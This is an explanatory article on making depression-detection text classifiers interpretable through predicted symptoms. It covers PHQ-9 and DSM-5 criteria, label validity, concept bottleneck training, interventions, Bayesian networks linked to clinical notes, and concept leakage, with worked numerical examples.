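# Explaining Clinical Text Classifiers Through Predicted Symptoms

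## Diagnosis from clinical text and explanation by symptoms

Clinical text classifiers are programs that predict a diagnosis, or a recorded proxy for one, from writing or transcribed speech about a patient. Most are now neural networks trained on many labelled examples. Such a network outputs a single label or score, which gives a clinician nothing to check, even if it is accurate. Some researchers therefore have the program first estimate whether the text shows symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and fatigue, then compute the diagnosis from those estimates. A clinician can compare the estimates with the text and the diagnostic rules, which may raise or lower their trust in the diagnosis.

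The texts vary. Hospital and clinic notes contain a clinician's account of the patient, shaped by professional judgement. Interview transcripts contain both the patient's own words and the interviewer's. In the widely used DAIC-WOZ interviews, a human operator controls an on-screen agent with a fixed set of questions. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) uses transcripts of routine primary care visits. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) uses Reddit posts. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) uses the first week of messages between 3,953 people and Ash, an AI mental health app.

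Programs also differ in what they predict, which may be the diagnosis in a patient's chart, the billing code a clinic attached to a visit, or the patient's score on a questionnaire. For social media, researchers usually use a cruder target, counting a person as depressed if he or she once posted something like "I was just diagnosed with depression" or took part in a depression forum.

### Depression and its nine symptoms

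Most early work on symptom-based detection covered only depression, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) noted in *Symptom Identification for Interpretable Detection of Multiple Mental Disorders*. Depression suits the method because its official definition is close to a checklist. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists nine symptoms. A major depressive episode requires at least five of them in the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Major Depressive Episode/Disorder Comparison* (2016) gives the full criteria, and UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) shows that the manual's later text revision keeps the five-of-nine rule.

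The PHQ-9 is a one-page patient questionnaire covering the same nine symptoms. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) tested it on 6,000 patients in *The PHQ-9*. Patients rate how often each problem has bothered them over the last two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27.

| DSM-5 symptom | What the PHQ-9 item asks about |
|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Feeling down, depressed or hopeless |
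| Loss of interest or pleasure | Little interest or pleasure in doing things |
| Change in weight or appetite | Poor appetite or overeating |
| Insomnia or excessive sleep | Trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much |
| Agitation or slowing that others can observe | Noticeable slowness or restlessness |
| Fatigue or low energy | Feeling tired |
| Worthlessness or excessive guilt | Feeling bad about oneself, or like a failure |
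| Impaired thinking, concentration or decisions | Trouble concentrating |
| Recurrent thoughts of death, or suicidal thoughts or acts | Thoughts of being better off dead, or of self-harm |

There are two ways to score the answers. The first follows the manual and requires at least five symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. A symptom counts if the patient rates it 2 ("more than half the days") or higher, except that suicidal thoughts count at any rating above zero. The second adds up the ratings and treats a total of 10 or more as a positive screen. The two methods can disagree. A patient who rates sleep, fatigue, appetite and concentration at 3 and everything else at 0 has a total of 12, but only four symptoms and neither of the two core ones. A patient who rates low mood and three other symptoms at 2, and suicidal thoughts at 1, meets the five-symptom rule with a total of 9.

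Even the five-symptom count is less strict than the manual, which requires most symptoms to be present nearly every day. When Kroenke and colleagues lowered the threshold from "nearly every day" to "more than half the days", the questionnaire identified 73% of the patients diagnosed by interview, up from 37%.

A diagnosis of major depression requires more than a symptom count, however strict. The SAMHSA table also requires that the symptoms cause significant distress or impairment, that they not come from a drug or a medical condition such as hypothyroidism, that the patient has never had a manic or hypomanic episode, and that a psychotic disorder does not explain the episode better. A patient with an underactive thyroid may therefore have five of the nine symptoms (low mood, fatigue, slowed thinking, weight gain and oversleeping) and still not have major depression. In a patient with a past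 manic episode, the same five symptoms suggest bipolar disorder. Kroenke and colleagues likewise expected the clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before making a final diagnosis from the questionnaire.

Symptom duration is especially hard to assess from text because people rarely say when they had their symptoms. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of their Reddit model that summed symptom scores over two-week windows, as the PHQ-9 does. It performed worse than their other versions because many windows contained too few posts.

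### How well the labels stand for a diagnosis

The closest thing to a reference standard for depression is a structured diagnostic interview, preferably by a clinician. Researchers compare other labels with it by sensitivity, the share of true cases the label identifies, and specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly excludes. Negeri, Levis and Sun (2021) pooled data on 44,503 participants from 100 studies in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*. Compared with semistructured interviews, a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85.

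Those figures are less impressive for a condition that most patients do not have. In the original validation by Kroenke and colleagues, a mental health professional interviewed 580 primary care patients, of whom 41 had major depression. Of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. The five-symptom count has a similar problem. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* reports a survey of 4,483 adults in Germany in which a structured interview confirmed only 54.5% of the cases that the questionnaire's algorithm had identified. A classifier that reproduced PHQ-9 results perfectly would also reproduce these errors.

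Billing codes err in the other direction, by missing cases. *Systematic review and assessment of validated case definitions for depression* (Fiest, Jette and colleagues, 2014) compared codes with 4,008 hospital charts in Calgary. About nine in ten patients with a depression code also had depression in the chart, but the study's new code definitions caught only 29% to 36% of the patients whose charts recorded it. A code is therefore decent evidence that someone wrote down a diagnosis of depression, but a missing code is poor evidence that no one did.

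PHQ-9 questionnaire scores and clinicians' diagnosis codes often identify different people as depressed. Tonge and Adams (2026), in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, had both for 644,387 patients, mostly from US community health centres. About 43% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, while 19% had a depression code. Even among patients who scored 26 or 27 out of 27, only 44.5% had one. Tonge and Adams then fitted decision trees to the same records with different labels. When the trees predicted clinicians' codes, the most influential features included being White, female and a smoker. Younger age and blood pressure became prominent when the trees predicted very high questionnaire scores. The inputs were structured record fields and the models were weak, so the particular features may not carry over to text. But a text model that predicts "depression" will surely still predict whatever its label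 recorded, and explanations of its predictions will be about that label.

Social media labels are probably the least rigorous. In one collection that Nguyen and colleagues use, the depressed group consists of members of a depression forum, and the control group consists of people from a general question-and-answer forum. No clinician assessed either group to assign these labels.

Studies in this literature often report two measures of accuracy, AUC and F1. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct), and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. In Tieleman and colleagues' test set, about 80% of users scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. A dummy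 classifier that called everybody depressed reached an F1 of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.50, while the real model reached an F1 of 0.92 and an AUC of 0.88.

### From text to symptoms to diagnosis

The model of Tieleman and colleagues goes straight from conversation to total score. If it predicts 14, a clinician cannot tell from the number whether the patient wrote about insomnia and fatigue or about wanting to die. The two-step alternative puts the symptoms in between. Write x for the text, c for the list of symptom values and y for the diagnosis:

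x → c → y

The model's symptom predictor g turns the text x into symptom outputs, usually a probability for each symptom. The diagnosis layer f then turns those outputs into a diagnosis, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)).

The general form comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020), which traces the basic idea to 2009 work on faces and animals. The paper uses "concept" for any human-readable property between input and answer. In its main medical example, a model estimated ten clinical findings from a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then graded the arthritis from those estimates alone. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani and colleagues, 2026) still describes the model in the same two parts. For depression, Nguyen and colleagues built nine symptom classifiers, one per PHQ-9 item, and another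 model that uses their outputs across a user's posts to decide whether the user is depressed.

The diagnosis layer receives only the symptom outputs, so two patients with identical outputs get the same diagnosis, whatever else their notes contain. This makes the outputs worth reading as an explanation. However, a model whose only intermediate outputs are the nine PHQ-9 symptoms has no output for a thyroid result or a past manic episode, either of which could rule out major depressive disorder. Its designers would have to add concepts for these findings or leave the clinician to check for them.

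A screen that reads "low mood 0.9, insomnia 0.8, depression likely" does not reveal whether the model works this way. The symptom statement can stand in three different places:

- On the path to the diagnosis, as in x → c → y. Change a symptom value and the diagnosis layer computes a new answer, which may differ from the old one.
- Beside the diagnosis, as a side output. The model predicts symptoms and diagnosis separately from the same text, which Koh and colleagues write as c ← x → y. Changing a symptom value leaves the diagnosis exactly where it was. Nguyen and colleagues mention an earlier system of this family, which had PHQ-9 symptoms as an auxiliary task during training.
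- After the diagnosis, when a separate procedure produces a symptom statement for a finished model. It may write a sentence of explanation, or it may read symptoms off the network's internal activity.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, read symptoms from a language model's internal activations. They recorded activations on symptom descriptions from clinical instruments, built one direction per group of symptoms, and measured how far new text lay along each. The readings kept the rank order of clinicians' annotations for mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality. But they used a different direction to separate depressive from non-depressive text, so the classification does not use the symptom readings.

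Some models use both the predicted symptoms and the original text to make the diagnosis. Editing a predicted symptom then affects the diagnosis, but as Koh and colleagues point out, the text still affects it directly, and nobody can change one symptom in isolation.

### Justifying and challenging a diagnosis

Predicted symptoms *justify* a diagnosis when they appear in the text and are sufficient for the diagnosis. They *challenge* it when they are missing from the text, are insufficient, or indicate another diagnosis.

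A symptom counts as being in the text only if the text attributes it to the patient. Zhang and colleagues give the examples "I don't have panic attack" and "Is it panic attack?", which mention a symptom that is absent or in doubt. Nguyen and colleagues also had to filter out posts that describe a friend's or relative's symptoms, or describe a symptom only hypothetically. If a model gives insomnia a score of 0.9 and the only mention of sleep concerns the patient's sister, the explanation gives the clinician a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

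Whether predicted symptoms suffice for a diagnosis must be judged by a standard from outside the model. A diagnosis layer may predict depression from fatigue, insomnia and poor concentration because those symptoms accompanied the depression label in its training data. The DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms, including at least one of the two core symptoms, so these three are not enough. Even when the predicted symptoms meet that rule, they satisfy only the symptom part of the definition, so they can justify a diagnosis in this sense and still fall well short of establishing it.

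Zhang and colleagues mapped 38 symptoms onto seven disorders and found that depressed mood and inattention each belong to as many as five of them. A high output for depressed mood is therefore weak evidence for depression over anxiety or bipolar disorder unless the outputs for other symptoms help distinguish them. In case studies, the researchers also used symptom predictions to identify users whose automatically assigned diagnosis was wrong.

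An explanation can support a diagnosis without accurately describing how the model reached it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the prediction. They give the example of an added text generator that learns from human-written explanations and produces plausible ones with no guarantee of faithfulness. Such a generator might attribute a depression diagnosis to low mood and lost sleep, regardless of what the classifier used.

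An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Tieleman and colleagues cite a finding by Burdisso and colleagues that many models for the DAIC-WOZ interviews get their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted prompts, more than from anything the participant says. An explanation that highlighted the interviewer's questions would look absurd to a psychiatrist, but it would be correct about the model and very useful.

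Plausibility and faithfulness may well go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them in explanations written by language models, though the sample was small and another language model judged plausibility. But a correlation gives little assurance about any single explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone is about to act on it.

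A clinician can sometimes challenge a classifier's diagnosis without a faithful explanation of it. If the classifier predicts depression but a side output correctly identifies only two depressive symptoms in the patient's text, the clinician has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. However, the side output cannot show how the classifier reached its diagnosis, including whether it relied on those symptoms.

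Predicted symptoms are more likely to explain a diagnosis faithfully if the model uses them to make it, but Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that any design is inherently interpretable. The structure guarantees that the diagnosis depends on the predicted symptom scores, but not that the score labelled "insomnia" tracks insomnia. Koh and colleagues accordingly state that the value of editing a concept depends on how well the predicted concepts match the true ones.

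## How symptom probabilities produce and test a diagnosis

A symptom predictor usually starts by computing a raw score for each symptom, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the logit into a probability, so that a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88. With ℓⱼ(x) as the logit for symptom j in text x, the symptom output is

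pⱼ = σ(ℓⱼ(x))

A general-purpose language model can do the same job without training on symptom labels. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, put yes-or-no questions about a patient's record to a language model and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word:

pⱼ = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the output is 0.75. The method split long notes into chunks and kept the highest value for each question. One clear mention of a symptom is therefore enough to give a high output, and a denial in another chunk cannot lower it.

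The simplest diagnosis layer is a logistic regression on these outputs:

P(y = 1) = σ(b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ)

Each weight w sets how far its symptom moves the score, and the intercept b sets the score for a text with no symptoms. The sum in brackets is the log-odds of the diagnosis, the logarithm of P/(1 − P).

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires texts that have both symptom labels and a diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them.

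| Training | What the symptom predictor learns | What the diagnosis layer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Symptom labels, from the text | The diagnosis, from the true symptom labels |
| Sequential | Symptom labels, from the text; it then stays fixed | The diagnosis, from the predictor's outputs |
| Joint | Symptom labels and diagnosis together | The diagnosis, from the predictor's outputs, at the same time |

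Joint training minimises a single quantity:

diagnosis error + λ × symptom error

The designer chooses λ. As λ approaches zero, the symptom labels stop affecting training, and the model becomes an ordinary black box with symptom names attached to one of its layers. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows large.

Under independent and sequential training, the diagnosis has no influence on the symptom predictor. An insomnia output of 0.9 is the predictor's estimate of the insomnia label, whether or not that helps the diagnosis. However, the diagnosis layer's weights mean different things under the two schemes. An independently trained layer learns only from true symptom values, so its weight for insomnia reflects how much confirmed insomnia counts toward the diagnosis. In use it receives values such as 0.6, which never occurred in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck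 Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch as the drawback of the scheme that best preserves the human meaning of the concepts. A sequentially trained layer has adapted to the predictor's mistakes, so a small weight may mean that the symptom is poorly predicted rather than unimportant.

In joint training, errors in the diagnosis also change the symptom predictor. The insomnia output can come to reflect anything in the text that helps predict depression, including things unrelated to sleep. This is one source of leakage. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) warns that jointly trained concepts may be less faithful to their intended meaning.

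Koh and colleagues saw this trade-off in their knee x-ray models. Without corrections, the independent model had a slightly larger typical error than the other two (0.435 against 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3). When they replaced all ten predicted findings with radiologists' values, the independent model did best. In a joint model with λ at only 0.01, the correct findings made the grades slightly worse, evidently because the model's outputs no longer represented the findings they were named after.

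Nguyen and colleagues trained their Reddit model sequentially, freezing the nine symptom classifiers so that they would not drift away from detecting symptoms. However, freezing only keeps an output as close to the symptom as its training labels were, and these labels came from posts that matched written patterns such as "can't sleep". In another version, they added a tenth output with no symptom label, which learned whatever else helped to predict depression. Such an output may improve the predictions, but a clinician cannot use it to justify a diagnosis because nobody has defined what it means.

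### A constructed case

An invented note reports that a patient wakes early, has no appetite, is tired and sees friends less, but denies feeling sad. The outputs and weights below are also invented.

| Symptom | Output | Weight | Term (weight × output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep problems | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Appetite change | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.450 |
| Fatigue | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| Loss of interest | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.900 |
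| Low mood | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.450 |
| The other four symptoms | 0 | any | 0 |
| Intercept | | | −2.500 |
| Total (log-odds) | | | 0.675 |

The diagnosis score is σ(0.675), or 0.66.

The terms add up exactly to the log-odds, so they fully account for this last step. They also show that fatigue and loss of interest contributed equally even though their weights differ. But they don't show how the step before produced the probabilities, so a clinician cannot learn from the table why "sees friends less" led to 0.6 for loss of interest, or why low mood is at 0.3 when the patient denies sadness.

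Even for the last step, the terms are easy to misread because they compare the patient with someone who has no symptoms. If the average patient at this clinic has a fatigue output of 0.8, fatigue barely distinguishes this patient. A symptom with an output of 0 counts against the diagnosis even though its term is 0, because the intercept of −2.5 starts every patient at a score of 0.08 and only symptoms can raise it.

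An intervention replaces one output, keeps the others and recomputes the diagnosis. Setting loss of interest to 0 lowers the score from 0.66 to 0.44. Setting low mood to 0 instead gives 0.56, and setting both to 0 gives 0.34. The patient denies low mood, which is a good reason to change that output. Whether to change loss of interest depends on why the patient sees friends less. If tiredness is the only reason, loss of interest becomes 0 and the score falls below 0.5, so the diagnosis depends on how one ambiguous phrase is interpreted.

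Interventions are more complicated when the diagnosis layer takes logits instead of probabilities, as in some of the bird-identification models that Koh and colleagues also built, because no finite logit corresponds to certainty. They therefore set the logit of an absent feature to the 5th percentile of its values in training, and that of a present feature to the 95th. A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but without corrections it misidentified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used logits. In the knee models, corrections also helped less when the diagnosis layer was a weighted sum than when it was a small neural network. Koh and colleagues could not explain this, but it suggests that a model with an easily interpreted diagnosis layer may benefit less from corrections.

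Correcting some of the outputs can even reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of jointly trained models with soft concepts dipped partway through a series of corrections, and attributes the dips to leakage.

Correcting one symptom also leaves the other symptom probabilities unchanged. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) attributes this to the standard assumption that concepts are independent once the input is known. A clinician who learns that the patient isn't sad would probably become less sure about loss of interest too, but the model keeps its probability at 0.6. Some newer designs also update related concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) offers this alongside an intervention that changes only the final prediction. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a correction affects only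 the concepts downstream of it in a causal graph, so it does not spread through mere correlations.

Each weight measures how a symptom correlates with the diagnosis label in the training data, given the other symptoms in the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which may be an excellent predictor of arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling output could improve the model's grade, but producing or removing swelling in a real knee would not change whether the patient has arthritis. Likewise, the drop to 0.44 in the constructed case describes the model's behavior and does not mean that reviving the patient's interest in friends would treat depression.

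The weights also do not reliably rank the symptoms by importance. If poor sleep and fatigue always occurred together in the training data, a weight of 0.5 on poor sleep and 1.0 on fatigue would fit exactly as well as the reverse.

### The case against the five-symptom rule

If an output above 0.5 counts as a symptom, this patient has four symptoms: poor sleep, appetite change, fatigue and loss of interest. Loss of interest meets the DSM-5 requirement for a core symptom, but the DSM-5 also requires five symptoms in total.

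A cut-off at 0.5 throws away the difference between 0.6 and 0.95, so it is worth calculating the chance that the patient meets the rule. The other four outputs are 0, which means that all five remaining symptoms must be present. If they are independent, the chance is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.14

Depressive symptoms tend to occur together, so the true figure may well be higher. But five symptoms cannot all be present more often than the least likely of them is, which caps the chance at 0.30 whatever the dependence. (Both figures assume that the outputs are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the texts with a low-mood output of 0.3 really do show low mood.)

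The model's score is 0.66, and the chance of meeting the criterion is at most 0.30. These numbers do not contradict each other, because the score estimates how likely the patient is to have the depression label used in training, and a patient can get that label from a billing code or a high questionnaire total without having five symptoms. But if someone reads 0.66 as the probability of major depression, the 0.30 limit is a good reason to challenge it. If the clinician accepts the patient's denial and sets low mood to 0, the chance of five symptoms falls to zero, while the score falls only to 0.56.

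Better weights would not fix the problem, because no weighted sum with a cut-off can reproduce the DSM-5 rule. To show this, we can give each core symptom weight a and each of the other seven weight b, and call the cut-off t.

- Seven non-core symptoms alone must not qualify, so 7b < t. One core symptom and four others must qualify, so a + 4b ≥ t. Together these require a > 3b.
- Both core symptoms and only two others must not qualify, so 2a + 2b < t. Since a + 4b ≥ t, this requires a < 2b.

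The two conditions cannot both hold, because b must be positive for a fifth symptom to change the diagnosis. Unequal weights within each group also fail, because averaging them would give an equal-weight solution, and none exists. A designer who wants the rule must add it as a separate check or use a more flexible diagnosis layer.

The challenge may still confirm the diagnosis. The output for poor concentration is 0, but the note never mentions concentration, and perhaps nobody asked. If the clinician asks and the patient reports trouble concentrating, that could be the fifth symptom. The weighted sum cannot distinguish a symptom the patient denied from one that never came up.

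### From disease to symptoms

Textbooks usually describe the relation the other way round: a disease causes certain symptoms, each with some probability. A Bayesian network represents this as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects and a set of probabilities for each variable given its causes. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the symptoms to the disease. If exactly one of several rival diseases is present, and each symptom depends only on the disease, the probability of disease D is proportional to

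P(D) × (product of P(symptom | D) over the symptoms present) × (product of 1 − P(symptom | D) over the symptoms absent)

An absent symptom therefore counts against every disease that usually causes it, and most heavily against the one that causes it most often.

Rabaey, Heytens and Demeester (2024), in *SimSUM*, obtained numbers for such a network from a medical expert and used them to simulate 10,000 visits to a primary care doctor. For several symptoms they used a "noisy-OR" formula, in which each cause present has its own independent chance of producing the symptom:

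P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Here p₀ is the chance that something outside the network produces the symptom, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each cause present produces it. For cough, the expert chose 0.07 for outside causes, 0.85 for pneumonia and 0.7 for a common cold. The chance of coughing is therefore 86% for a patient with pneumonia alone and 72% for a patient with only a cold. For nasal symptoms such as a runny nose, the chances are 10% with pneumonia and 73% with a cold.

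If colds are 20 times as common as pneumonia (an invented figure), a patient who has one of the two illnesses has a 4.8% chance of having pneumonia before symptoms are considered. A cough raises the chance only to 5.6%, because colds cause coughs too. If the coughing patient has no nasal symptoms, it rises to 17%, and if the patient has them, it falls to 0.8%. The absence of nasal symptoms is much stronger evidence for pneumonia than the cough is.

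When there are two possible diagnoses and each symptom is either present or absent, this calculation is a weighted sum of the same form as the logistic layer. But its numbers are easier to check, because a doctor can judge whether pneumonia causes a cough in 86% of cases. The calculation can also leave an unknown symptom out of the product, whereas the logistic layer requires a value for it.

The resemblance ends when several causes can be present at once. Nasal symptoms multiply the odds of a cold by 7.3 in a patient without hay fever, but by only 1.1 in a patient known to have it, because hay fever alone causes nasal symptoms 85% of the time. A logistic layer with one fixed weight for nasal symptoms cannot make that adjustment.

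A network can also distinguish a symptom that the doctor doesn't mention from one recorded as absent. The expert estimated that doctors mention nasal symptoms in 95% of notes when the patient has them and in 10% when the patient does not. Not mentioning them is therefore strong evidence that the patient has none, and it multiplies the odds of pneumonia over a cold by 2.9, almost as much as recording their absence (3.3). The expert expected doctors to record an absent cough 90% of the time, so not mentioning a cough reduces the odds of pneumonia over a cold by only about a tenth, while recording its absence halves them.

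These figures depend on why the patient came. The finished notes mention an absent cough only 64.5% of the time, probably because about a third of the simulated patients had no respiratory symptoms and came about something else. The constructed depression note would require an estimate of how often doctors record that a patient concentrates normally, which would surely differ between psychiatrists and surgeons.

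### Joining the networks to text

To use a Bayesian network on real notes, its designers have to get the text into it. Rabaey, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Reasoning over Tabular Data and Text with Bayesian Networks*, compared two ways of doing so. They simulated 5,000 patients from a general practitioner's network, which covered the season, two illnesses (pneumonia and upper respiratory infection) and five symptoms. A language model was given each patient's symptoms, but not the illness, and wrote a note. The researchers deleted fever and pain from the structured records so that only the notes contained them. A separate model converted each note into a list of 768 numbers.

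Their generative design follows the causal direction by treating the note as an effect of the illnesses and symptoms. It fits a bell-shaped distribution of notes to each of the 32 combinations of two illnesses and three recorded symptoms. The discriminative design reverses the arrows between the note and these variables. It uses 12 small neural classifiers to estimate each illness and symptom from the note and from that variable's causes in the network, then combines their outputs with the recorded symptoms using Bayes' rule.

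The measure was average precision, which is higher when a model ranks true cases above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.01 for pneumonia here.

| Model | Average precision for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Network with three recorded symptoms, no text | 0.09 |
| Generative network with text | 0.59 |
| Plain neural network with the same records and text | 0.66 |
| Discriminative network with text | 0.75 |
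| Network with all five symptoms recorded, no text | 0.83 |

The test set contained only 14 cases of pneumonia, so the order of the middle three is uncertain, but the jump from 0.09 is too large to be luck. The text added almost nothing for upper respiratory infection, which was far more common and which the three recorded symptoms already predicted well.

The most important result for explanation came when the researchers removed the direct link between the note and the illnesses, so that the text could affect the diagnosis only through the three named symptoms. Average precision for pneumonia fell to about 0.10 in the discriminative design and 0.09 in the generative one, so nearly all the benefit of the text had come through the direct link. A clinician who inspected the outputs for cough, breathlessness and nasal symptoms would have missed the fever and chest pain behind the diagnosis.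 The last row of the table suggests that naming the missing symptoms and adding them to the network would be a better remedy than a direct link. That row's figure is optimistic, though, because the network received the true values of all five symptoms instead of extracting them from text.

Rabaey, Tench and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence*, turned the problem round and used the patient's record to improve the symptom outputs. Suppose a text classifier gives a symptom a probability of 0.8, while the network expects it in only 30% of patients with this record. Their method treats the classifier's output as an uncertain observation and applies Bayes' rule:

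(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

A second component, the "consistency node", learns from training patients whether the text classifier or the network is more often right when they disagree, and weights them accordingly. In one example, the note describes breathlessness without using the word, and the text classifier gives it a probability of 63%. The asthma and pneumonia in the patient's record raise this to 78%, and the consistency node raises it to 89%.

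The method improved results slightly on the SimSUM patients. With 8,000 training patients, average precision for pain rose from 0.861 with text alone to 0.874. It rose from 0.752 to 0.772 when the researchers deleted the sentence containing each symptom mention in the test notes with 50% probability. The method helped little with patients who had pain that their notes never mentioned, although a second source should help most in these cases. The network alone did better than the text classifier on these patients, but with the full training set, the classifier gave pain such a low probability that combining the two was no better than using text alone.

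These symptom probabilities also need care when used as evidence for a diagnosis. The 89% for breathlessness is high partly because the record already lists pneumonia. A clinician who cited the breathlessness in support of pneumonia would be counting the diagnosis as evidence for itself. Rabaey and colleagues intended the method for filling gaps in records, where this circularity does no harm. In a diagnostic system, the network would have to estimate the symptoms without using the diagnosis being tested.

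Both of these studies used a network built by an expert. In *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead built the network from 66 to 144 patient notes or profiles, depending on the dataset. It listed the symptoms and risk factors, took the arrows from medical reference pages and estimated the probabilities itself. A second language model then questioned a simulated patient, recorded each symptom as confirmed or denied, and used the updated disease probabilities to choose its next question. The network assumes one active disease at a time, as in the formula above.

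Saley and colleagues scored the final list of diagnoses by the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a system that always ranked it first would score 1. On synthetic patients with 49 possible conditions, the network raised the score of a small model, Qwen3 8B, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the score of the much stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 0.78 to 0.76. They suggest that large models already do most of this reasoning implicitly. If so, the main benefit of a network for users of such models is that a clinician can inspect it.

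Inspection would have revealed two weaknesses in the network. Its probabilities were overconfident, although a single correction factor, fitted on training cases, nearly halved the error of its top probability on the synthetic patients. Its arrows were also a bigger problem than its probabilities. Once the list of symptoms and risk factors matched that of a reference network derived from a million cases, replacing the arrows raised the score of Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.66, and then replacing the probabilities raised it only to 0.71.

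In this system too, the final ranking can contradict the network's disease probabilities, because the language model produces the ranking from both those probabilities and the whole conversation. If a clinician changes "fever" from confirmed to denied, Bayes' rule gives the exact effect on the network's probabilities, but not on the diagnosis that the system reports.

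## Extra information carried by symptom probabilities

A symptom probability can help to predict a diagnosis for reasons that have nothing to do with the symptom. This is leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as the mutual information between the diagnosis and the soft symptoms, given the hard symptoms. With y for the diagnosis, c for the yes-or-no symptoms and ĉ for the probabilities:

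leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The formula takes the uncertainty about the diagnosis that remains when someone knows the true symptoms, and subtracts what remains when they also see the probabilities.

Suppose every patient at a clinic has insomnia and half of them have depression. A model predicts insomnia with a probability of 0.9 for the depressed patients and 0.6 for the rest. Learning that a patient has insomnia leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about depression, so the yes-or-no symptom carries 0 bits of information about it. The probability removes all the uncertainty, so it leaks 1 bit. Leakage is usually only partial. If 80% of the depressed patients and 20% of the others had a probability of 0.9, and everyone else had 0.6, the probability would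 leak 0.28 bits.

In the first version of the case, a diagnosis layer with a cut-off at 0.75 would classify every patient correctly, and the screen would show insomnia as the reason. But insomnia can't be the reason, because the patients without depression have it too. The outputs must reflect something else in the text, perhaps hopeless language, and the clinician cannot tell what. If the clinician correctly set insomnia to 1 for everyone, the layer would diagnose every patient with depression, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

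### Accurate predictions from irrelevant concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in the knee x-ray task used by Koh and colleagues. They trained models that used only one of the ten clinical findings as the intermediate step. When they gave a diagnosis layer the true value of that finding, its typical error on the severity scale was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. Jointly trained models, which had to predict the finding from the x-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. The joint model's error with all ten findings was 0.42, so adding the other nine barely helped. Each single output had evidently become a general arthritis score, although it was labelled as a specific finding.

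Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that neither joint nor sequential training works as intended, and suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that does. However, they attributed the extra information to joint training. Sequential training does not reward a model for learning about the final grade before its concept layer, and they described the sequential model's errors as similar to those obtained with the true finding. But the sequential model's errors were lower than those for nine of the ten findings, by as much as 0.09.

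Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training leaks information. Their task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and a model that used only the concepts should have been right half the time. The model that used the concept probabilities was right 69% of the time.

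Symptom probabilities carry extra information because a classifier's probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. Two images can both clearly not be a 4 and still lie at different distances from that boundary, and the distance reveals something about their shape. Likewise, an insomnia classifier might give 0.02 to a cheerful note about a holiday and 0.10 to a despairing note, though neither mentions sleep, and a diagnosis layer can use that difference.

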